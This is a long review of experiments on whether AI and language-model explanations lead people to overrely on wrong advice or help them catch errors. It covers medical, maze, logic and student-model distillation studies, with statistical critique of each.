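This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the effects stay the same as the AI gets worse. They probably wouldn't, since people who kept seeing an AI fail would trust it less, and a worse AI would make more obvious mistakes that people can catch. The break-even point also depends on the task. In the experiment with Theta, explanations raised agreement with right answers more than agreement with wrong ones, so the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 43 per cent. Explanations slightly improved average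 accuracy in that experiment, even though Theta was wrong half the time.

### Physicians and medical students

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. The physicians had to name the skin condition in each of 12 images, listing up to three possibilities, rather than choose between two diagnoses. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time. Without help, the physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5 per cent of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average.

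Physicians benefited from different kinds of help than lay people did. They gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with the language model's explanation, the smallest gain from any of the four kinds of help. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published version, and its figures for lay people are also unchanged. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that explanations held physicians back.

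Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall", and the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while for other people it becomes part of the evidence. The result is only weak support for this plausible account, because physicians who are right 11.5 per cent of the time have very little accuracy to lose. Also, a physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has relied on bad advice without becoming less accurate. In the lay task, which had only two options, anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have given up a correct one.

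The researchers also recruited 320 medical students to compare levels of training on the same task. They classed people as deferential if they were correct only on cases the AI got right, and found more deferential people among the students than among the physicians. But this measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would get two cases in a row wrong about 78 per cent of the time, and could easily be classed as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were worse at the task to begin with.

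The timing of advice may matter even for experts. Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before making any judgement. Among physicians who received language-model explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, the largest increase for any kind of help. But each of the eight conditions had only about 19 of the 153 physicians, so the increase amounts to roughly four people.

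One result does suggest that physicians used the explanations differently from lay people. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 with no AI, so the physicians had a better idea of when they were likely to be right. They were no more accurate than with other kinds of help. With the same kind of explanation, lay people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

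Chest X-rays provide a better test of whether medical training protects people. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 images, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with only the suggestion, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

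Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with the written explanation than with the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the AI was right but its explanation contained a lot of false information, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with the written explanation than with the heat map. So people followed the AI more readily with text than with heat maps in both situations, and the effects cancelled out in the average.

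These comparisons are between kinds of explanation, so they don't show that text is worse than no explanation. Kayser and colleagues found a significant difference from the no-explanation condition only in cases where the advice was wrong and radiologists had rated the content of the explanation as relatively accurate. In those cases, people were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI if they read the explanation. As with the asymmetrical mole, accurate statements about an image can support a wrong diagnosis.

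Participants did read the text. They took 43 seconds per image with a written explanation, compared with 36 without any. They also ranked the written explanations highest, and thought the system with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although the same model made all the predictions. Medical training, at least at this level, doesn't make people immune to overreliance. Specialists might do better, but we can't tell from the dermatology study, because its physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much.

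### Weak evidence on wrong advice

Studies that use a fairly accurate AI are limited because they collect far less data on wrong advice than on right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. They all received advice from an AI that was right about 12 of the cars, and half also read an explanation of the advice. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, a significant increase. The rate for wrong advice rose from 60.0 to 62.3 per cent, which was not significant.

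The researchers tested directly whether explanations affected reliance on right and wrong advice differently, and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.40). Explanations raised the odds of following right advice by 26 per cent. For wrong advice, the interval runs from a 17 per cent fall in the odds to a 45 per cent rise, so it includes an increase of the same size. The results therefore do not establish that explanations increased reliance only when the AI was right.

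The same experiment produced clearer evidence with another kind of supporting material. The AI had assessed each car three times, from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Some people saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the verdict more likely to be right, but when the separate assessments agreed, people who saw them followed the advice more often. The rate rose from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent for right advice and from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent for wrong advice. The criterion fell from about −0.4 to −0.8, and discriminability didn't improve. When the separate assessments conflicted, showing them made no difference.

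People in this experiment would still have judged more prices correctly if they had deferred more, since accepting every verdict would have made them right 75 per cent of the time. Those who saw explanations and separate assessments together were right 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for those who saw only the verdict.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones to avoid the imbalance between right and wrong advice. The questions came from a very difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem, and they earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Some saw only the answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Others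 also saw either its reasoning trace (the text the model produces while working towards an answer) or an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a different model.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer accepted 60.4 per cent of right answers and 54.2 per cent of wrong ones. With an explanation written afterwards, these rates rose to 74.0 and 58.0 per cent. With the reasoning trace, acceptance of right answers rose to 75.0 per cent while acceptance of wrong ones was almost unchanged at 54.0 per cent, as one would expect if the trace were informative. These figures don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards are "persuasive but not informative".

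The researchers' main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to those participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups came from the same population. Only an explanation that argued both for and against the answer noticeably lowered the acceptance of wrong answers, to 46.9 per cent. Even this effect is uncertain, because with 25 people per condition, each rate is based on about 100 judgements, and the difference between two rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

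People's sense of having understood was unreliable in this study. They rated 83 per cent of the explanations written afterwards as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces. Yet the explanations came from a model that had not produced the answer.

The table compares the four studies that test language-model explanations against a bare answer and report separate figures for right and wrong answers. It shows the percentage-point change in how often people followed the AI, and the resulting changes in d′ and c where the published rates are enough to calculate them.

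| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual questions (Kim)** | +8.8 | +6.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Moles, lay people (Xu)** | +4.8 | +6.5 | – | – |
| **Used cars (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*)** | +4.7 | +2.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Exam problems, explanation written afterwards (Palod)** | +13.6 | +3.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Exam problems, reasoning trace (Palod)** | +14.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

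The criterion fell in every row where it can be calculated, meaning that people accepted answers more readily. Discriminability, or how well people told right answers from wrong ones, didn't fall in any of those rows. It may have risen with the exam problems, where the explanations showed working that people could follow. The studies therefore agree more about explanations making people readier to accept answers than about how many more wrong answers people accept as a result.

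That difference arises because information and persuasion can offset each other. People accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers both with reasoning traces and without an explanation. If the criterion had fallen by the same amount but discriminability had not changed, they would have accepted about 62 per cent. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact number, but an unchanged acceptance rate for wrong answers clearly doesn't prove that an explanation had no persuasive effect.

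## When explanations help people catch errors

People tend to accept an answer more readily when it comes with an explanation, but checking the explanation can also expose a mistake that the answer alone would have hidden. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that overreliance is often a choice about how much effort to spend rather than an inescapable bias. They point out that people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss.

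On their account, someone who receives an AI's answer can solve the task themselves, check the answer, or simply accept it. Solving or checking takes time and effort but catches mistakes. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, but the person will be wrong whenever the AI is. People weigh these options, not necessarily consciously, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

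Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and a person earns 50 cents for each correct answer. Someone who checks every answer and corrects every mistake earns an extra 50 cents in one case out of five, or 10 cents per case on average. If checking takes more effort than 10 cents is worth to them, they are better off accepting every answer. The average gain from checking falls to a fifth of a cent if the reward is one cent, or to half a cent if the reward stays at 50 cents but the AI is right 99 per cent of the time. The account therefore implies that people have less reason to check an AI as it gets more accurate, even if each remaining mistake does as much harm as before.

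### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account on 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

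| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 340 | Size of maze, and whether people saw a highlighted route | Highlighted routes reduced overreliance, but only in the hardest mazes |
| **2** | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted or written route | Overreliance was lower with highlighted routes in medium and hard mazes |
| **3** | 286 (31 new) | How obvious the route made a mistake | The more obvious the mistake, the lower the overreliance |
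| **4** | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| **5** | 76 | Difficulty of the maze and type of route, with people choosing how much pay to give up for an explanation | People gave up more in harder mazes and for highlighted routes |

In the easy 10-by-10 mazes, people could find the exit without much trouble, and the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance. In the hard 50-by-50 mazes, tracing the highlighted route was far easier than searching for a way out, and overreliance fell. The researchers had also predicted a fall in the medium mazes but did not find one.

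The written routes contained the same information as the highlighted ones, but people had to map each word onto the maze. At every level of difficulty, the written routes produced about as much overreliance as no explanation. An explanation can therefore contain everything needed to catch a mistake and still not help if using it takes too much work. The written routes also did not raise overreliance, which is further evidence that the mere presence of an explanation does not increase trust.

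In the third study, one version of the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But the group was small, and a real system could colour its mistakes blue only if it already knew where they were, in which case it could correct them.

The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well, and the researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. This fits the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save, although 100 credits were worth only 5 or 10 cents.

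The maze tasks show that overreliance can vary, but they are an unusually favourable case because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error, and spotting it only required recognising a wall. But a language model can support a wrong answer with statements that are all true, as GPT-4V did when it correctly described a harmless mole as asymmetrical.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

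Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They think it matters much less whether the explanation shows how the AI actually reached its answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. A person might explore hundreds of dead ends before finding a way out, but can check a proposed route by following it once.

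The same type of explanation can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't confirm that a review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Even a route through a maze can fail the test. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest route to all three.

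Fok and Weld also classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. In all five tasks where verification was possible, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In the other 24, the explanations never clearly produced this result. However, Fok and Weld made the classification themselves when the results were already known, so later experiments are a better test.

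An explanation that people find clear may not help them verify the AI's advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or did both. Among 274 participants, none improved reliance compared with unexplained advice. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, yet people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

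*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seeing the mathematical working did not help 19 students judge whether answers to competition-level problems were correct, even though working ought to be easy to verify, since each step follows from the last. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the working, a difference well within chance. They could judge most answers without help, so they had little to gain, like people in the easy mazes.

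Zhu and colleagues also compared explanations from seven language models, using other models as judges. The most accurate models tended to write explanations that were less useful for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Rewording the explanations or adding statements of confidence did not help, but adding new information, such as the results of an external fact-check, did. These findings depend on the model judges, whose judgements agreed only moderately with the students'.

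### Logic questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of language-model explanations helping people catch errors. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and earned money for each correct answer. Everyone saw the same predictions from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. One group saw only the predictions, while the others also saw the model's probabilities for each option, an explanation written by a human expert, or an explanation written by the model.

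| | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction alone** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **With probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| **With expert's explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **With model's explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Recovery means that a person rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. A pure trust cue would raise agreement with right answers and lower recovery. The model's explanations raised both, as we would expect if they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. If we count every failure to recover as accepting the wrong answer, discriminability (d′) rises from about −0.3 with the prediction alone to 1.2 with the model's explanation. The decision criterion (c) falls from about −0.46 to −0.65, so people also became more willing to accept answers. If the explanations had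 only lowered the criterion, by enough to produce the same 89.2 per cent agreement with right answers, recovery would have fallen to about 6 per cent.

These values are approximate because some people who failed to recover will have chosen a third answer, neither the AI's nor the right one. This is unlikely to explain the improvement, because people who saw only predictions would have had to accept fewer than 20 per cent of the wrong answers to discriminate as well as those who read the model's explanations.

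People who read the model's explanations were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. But each group had only 20 people, so the rise in recovery is from 22 successes out of 80 to 38, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

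The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. With a language model's explanations, students agreed with 84.2 per cent of right answers but recovered from only 16.2 per cent of wrong ones. This was the lowest recovery rate of any kind of help tested, though the differences were not statistically significant. In another experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer to each puzzle and then an explanation of it. The explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged (49.8 per cent before and 48.8 after), but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

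A logic question is written in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the explanation back into shapes, much as people had to map the written routes onto the maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the difference, but acknowledge that they can't isolate its effect because the two tasks also used different models and explanations of different quality.

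### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) also report in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that explanations helped people catch errors. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. Some had no AI, while others received a short diagnosis from GPT-4, a step-by-step explanation of its diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons. Radiologists who received the step-by-step explanation were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who received the short diagnosis (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 12.2 points more accurate than those with no AI.

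When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with the step-by-step version and 30.6 per cent with the short one. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The clearest difference was in cases where GPT-4 made the right diagnosis but explained it badly. Radiologists followed this advice 94.0 per cent of the time with the step-by-step version and 81.2 per cent with the short one.

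The two groups also received different advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave the short version. That difference alone could raise the accuracy of someone who followed the advice by up to five percentage points. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of the step-by-step version was no longer significant (94.0 per cent correct, compared with 89.6). The step-by-step version still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice. Step-by-step explanations may therefore have helped these radiologists, but probably by making them more willing to follow good advice.

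The list of five diagnoses had the worst effect on errors. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

### Deciding first and explaining uncertainty

Designers can change the procedure instead of the explanation, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures, which they call cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they also made people follow right advice less often. People who reject more advice, whether right or wrong, have raised their threshold for accepting it without getting better at telling which advice is right.

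Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found more overreliance among people who made their own prediction before seeing an AI's advice. They asked 300 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. About half of the participants made their own prediction first. Their odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer were about 1.6 times as high as those of participants who saw the advice immediately, whether or not the advice came with an explanation. The explanations themselves had no significant effect on overreliance.

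This surprised the researchers, who thought people with little at stake might stick to their first answer. It also makes reliance harder to measure, because many experiments ask for a first answer, and asking may itself change how much people defer. It is unclear whether asking makes people defer more or less, since the dermatology physicians who read explanations seemed to defer less when they decided first.

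Another approach is to explain why the AI might be wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people, who saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as conflicts between the documents.

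| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| **Reasons for the verdict** | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| **Reasons for uncertainty** | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The three groups did not differ significantly, and their discriminability was nearly identical. The explanations of uncertainty may have made people slightly more reluctant to use any verdict. Some readers understandably found them confusing. For a claim that windmills never repay the energy spent on building them, the reasons for the verdict included a quotation saying that a windmill on a good site could do so in three years or less. The reasons for uncertainty mostly paired text fragments, such as "expended to" and "invested in building", which give a reader little to check.

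All three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues credit the documents, which people said they used more than anything else. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. It does show that explanations can lead people to check less. 83 per cent of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 57 per cent of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55 per cent of those who read reasons for uncertainty.

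### Incentives, expertise and the task

The larger bonus in the maze experiments reduced overreliance, but higher stakes don't always have this effect. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures, with unexplained advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The high-stakes group believed that they could lose a £4.50 bonus and that the disease was life-threatening. For the other group, the bonus was £1.50 and the disease was mild. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but accepted more wrong advice.

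The two results may differ because extra effort helps only when it can settle the question. Anyone who spends long enough on a maze will find the exit, but someone who keeps staring at an ambiguous picture may become less sure and defer to the AI. Johnson offers a similar explanation. However, both groups rated the task as equally important, so the difference in stakes may not have felt large.

Expertise should help people catch errors because it determines what they can check, but experts may also reject more advice, whether right or wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Novices followed too much wrong advice, and experts sometimes rejected right advice. Written explanations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Researchers can't randomly assign years of training, so comparisons between experts and novices may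 also reflect other differences between them.

The effect of task type is also hard to isolate. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the difficulty of a single task, but the contrast between logic questions and visual puzzles comes from separate experiments that differed in several ways. Ease of checking has the best experimental support, because the highlighted and written routes contained the same information and differed mainly in how much work they took to use. That evidence comes from mazes, where a mistake always shows up as a broken wall. None of these experiments deliberately varied how easy a language model's explanation was to check while keeping the answers and the type of reader the same.

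## How a student model learns from an explanation

The people in the maze and logic experiments saw an answer and its explanation when they decided. A student model gets explanations only during training and is scored by its simulation accuracy on new cases. Pruthi and colleagues chose this measure because they think an explanation should convey how a system makes decisions so that its recipient can predict the next one.

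### One teacher and two students

In the researchers' main experiment, the teacher is BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It classifies 93.5 per cent of its test reviews correctly. The researchers record its classification of each review they give it, even when it is wrong. An explanation method then highlights the tenth of each review that it scores as most important to the classification.

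The researchers train one student on the reviews and verdicts alone, and another on the same reviews and verdicts plus the highlights. Both students then label new reviews without any highlights. If f_T(x) is the teacher's verdict on a review x, and f_S(x) is the student's, the simulation accuracy is:

A(f_S, f_T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

The term 1{...} equals 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 when they differ, and E takes the average over the test reviews. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two students:

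Value = A(student trained with explanations, teacher) − A(student trained without, teacher)

A student model already learns a great deal from reviews and verdicts, so measuring what an explanation adds requires subtracting the student's score without it. One student trained on 2,000 reviews without highlights matched the teacher on 92.6 per cent of new reviews. The same kind of student reached 95.2 per cent when it was also given highlights taken from the teacher's attention, the weights the teacher gives to different words. By this measure, those highlights added 2.6 percentage points.

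Someone could cheat by giving the student all the teacher's parameters as the "explanation". The student could copy them and match the teacher perfectly, but no person could make sense of them. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only explanations people can read and by including students whose design differs from the teacher's.

One study compared seven ways of choosing which words to highlight. Attention did best overall. LIME, a popular method that removes words from a text and measures how the model's prediction changes, was among the least effective.

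### How highlights become a training signal

Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, which normally depends only on how badly the model predicts the verdict. The researchers used two methods to make the penalty depend on the highlights as well.

Attention regularization penalizes the student when its attention falls on different words from those highlighted in the teacher's explanation. If the explanation highlights "poorly acted", a student that puts most of its attention on the director's name receives a larger penalty than one that concentrates on the highlighted phrase. The student gradually learns which kinds of words to attend to, and can still do so without the highlights.

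Multitask learning also trains the student to predict which words the explanation highlighted. The student uses the same internal representation of the review for both tasks, so learning to find the important words can also improve how well it classifies reviews.

To check that students could learn from good explanations in these ways, Pruthi and colleagues first used passages that people had marked in film reviews. With 600 reviews, attention regularization raised accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent, while multitask learning made almost no difference. With 1,200 reviews, both methods helped. The students' accuracy tended to fall as the researchers randomly removed more of the marks (a correlation of −0.72), so the score reflects at least a crude kind of quality.

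Explanations also help less when the student has more training examples. In a question-answering task, explanations from a teacher model added up to 7.9 points with 250 examples, up to 2.9 with 4,000, and nothing with 16,000. The student could eventually learn from examples alone what the explanations had helped it learn sooner.

### Highlights that carry no information

Pruthi and colleagues included two kinds of useless highlights as controls. Random highlights mark a tenth of the review at random. Trivial highlights mark the first tenth if the verdict is positive and the second tenth if it is negative, so they reveal only the verdict. The table gives simulation accuracy for four of the students. BERT-base and BERT-large are transformers, the design behind current language models, and the BiLSTM is an older, weaker network.

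| | BERT-base, attention regularization, 2,000 reviews | BERT-base, multitask, 8,000 reviews | BERT-large, attention regularization, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No highlights** | 92.6% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 71.1% |
| **Random** | 92.4% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 75.8% |
| **Trivial** | 88.3% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| **Attention** | 95.2% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 78.1% |

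Across all the transformer students, random highlights changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. Trivial highlights raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points and lowered it by as much as 8.7.

Trivial highlights don't help the student because they only repeat the verdict, which it already has during training. At test time the highlights are gone, and the student can't infer which tenth of the review they would have marked without the verdict. With attention regularization, the highlights harm the student's learning by pulling its attention towards the start of the review and away from the words that express an opinion.

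An explanation can raise the score only if it helps the student work out the teacher's rule from the examples, so a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information, should not raise it.

The finding that useless explanations don't help is well supported for the transformer students, but less certain for weak students like the BiLSTM. Random highlights raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 4.7 points and trivial ones by 6.3, almost as much as the 7.0 points from attention. Pruthi and colleagues mark neither gain as statistically significant, and with 8,000 reviews the gains shrank to 1.3 and 0.6 points. The gains may be noise, or any second training task may help a weak student that has little data.

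### What counts as information for a model

Text can teach a model without making sense to a person. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small language models on multiple-choice questions, using the correct answers and rationales written by a larger model. Unlike Pruthi and colleagues, they scored the students against the correct answers. On one set of questions, adding a rationale after each answer raised GPT-2's accuracy from 63.1 to 70.9 per cent. When the researchers scrambled the word order of every rationale, GPT-2 still reached 69.6 per cent. One scrambled rationale, which had originally explained why a bodybuilder can probably throw a baseball faster than a nerd, began "Baseball a faster throw to ability". Training on a few key words from each rationale worked as well as training on the whole text.

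When the rationale came before the answer, scrambling the rationale's words cut the student's accuracy from 67.2 to 34.6 per cent. Word order mattered here because the student had to write its own rationale before answering.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tried something close to a placebic explanation for models, by putting a string of meaningless placeholders before the answer. This improved GPT-2's accuracy somewhat, perhaps because it gave the model more computation steps, but the gain levelled off at about 11 placeholders and never matched the gain from real rationales.

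The explanations that teach a student model best may be the ones people find hardest to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on four kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people to rate the text, 25 for each kind. The long, unedited reasoning traces of DeepSeek R1 produced the most accurate students. People also rated these traces the least interpretable, at an average of 3.39 out of 5, and rated the mental effort of reading them at 4.59 out of 5.

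In another experiment, Bhambri and colleagues trained student models on correct answers paired with deliberately wrong reasoning, and this did not reliably make the models less accurate. One question asked where else a man had worked while employed by Haigazian University. A student trained on wrong reasoning cited a job at a Royal Air Force college, then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia, although a person who followed that reasoning would have got the answer wrong.

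Conversely, text that looks empty to a person can teach a model something. In subliminal learning, researchers tell a teacher model to love some animal and have it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes comes to favour the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile. In one setting, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but it was only 12.9 per cent when they left out the standard instruction that had opened every training example. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on. It is unlikely to distort many scores, but because of it, a researcher can't tell just by reading an explanation whether a student could learn something from it.

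### Why the score cannot register overreliance

Simulation accuracy takes no account of whether the teacher is right. If the teacher is right in a share *p* of cases, the score splits into two parts:

A = *p* × (match rate when the teacher is right) + (1 − *p*) × (match rate when the teacher is wrong)

The student's score measures how often it matches the teacher, so matching a wrong answer raises the score as much as matching a right one. Suppose the teacher answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that copies all the teacher's answers scores 100 per cent, while a student that answers every question correctly scores only 80 per cent.

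The film-review results show that students copy the teacher's mistakes. The teacher was wrong about 6.5 per cent of reviews, but the best student disagreed with it on 3.4 per cent. Even if every disagreement was on a review the teacher got wrong, the student repeated the teacher's mistake on at least 3.1 per cent of reviews, which is nearly half of the teacher's mistakes. This assumes that the teacher was about as accurate on the student's test reviews as on its own full test set. For the matching student trained without highlights, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1.4 per cent. Copying a mistake raises the student's score, which is reasonable when the aim is to predict the teacher.

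Reporting the two match rates separately would not make the score a measure of overreliance. The student sees no verdict or explanation at test time, so when it gives the same wrong answer as the teacher, it has learned the same faulty rule rather than been persuaded. It resembles a trainee doctor who has picked up a supervisor's blind spot, not a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because a colleague is persuasive.

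The student also never chooses whether to accept an answer, so it has no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate discriminability (d′) or the decision criterion (c). We therefore can't say that explanations leave a student's criterion unchanged.

A high score could still be a good sign for the people who use the system. Someone who can predict that a classifier will misclassify sarcastic reviews has a reason to ignore its labels on them. But that person also has to recognise that the label is wrong, which the student-model test doesn't measure.

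### The same test with human students

Pruthi and colleagues also ran a version of the test on 30 crowdworkers. Each person read 60 film reviews, 40 of them with highlights explaining the teacher's verdict, and guessed its verdict on the other 20. The researchers chose the reviews so that the teacher was wrong on half of them, so a person who judged every review correctly would have scored only 50 per cent.

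People guessed 68 per cent of the verdicts correctly after seeing highlights from LIME, 69 per cent after seeing highlights from attention, and 75 per cent after seeing random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.35 for random against LIME, 0.14 for random against attention, and 0.87 for LIME against attention). The student models had ranked attention first, which might suggest that they are a poor guide to what helps people.

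The study is too small to rule out a small advantage for attention highlights over random ones. If the three groups were equal in size and the researchers used ordinary t-tests, attention could have been anything from about 14 points worse to 2 points better, which makes a large advantage unlikely in this task. Attention had helped the transformer students by only 1.4 to 2.6 points. With 20 guesses per person, a study would need roughly 240 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2.6-point gain. This study also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any highlights helped.

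Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test of the same kind, recruiting 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images without explanations. Some saw heat maps of the areas that mattered to the classifier. Others saw uninformative maps, which a program computed from the image without using the classifier. The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's label in the third round. SmoothGrad is the heat-map method that the researchers found most useful overall.

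| | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No map** | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| **Uninformative map** | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| **SmoothGrad** | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions for the dogs and the leaves. The husky classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds such as snow, and a heat map makes that easy to spot. No method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows where to look but not what to notice there, which is a problem when two animals have very similar ears.

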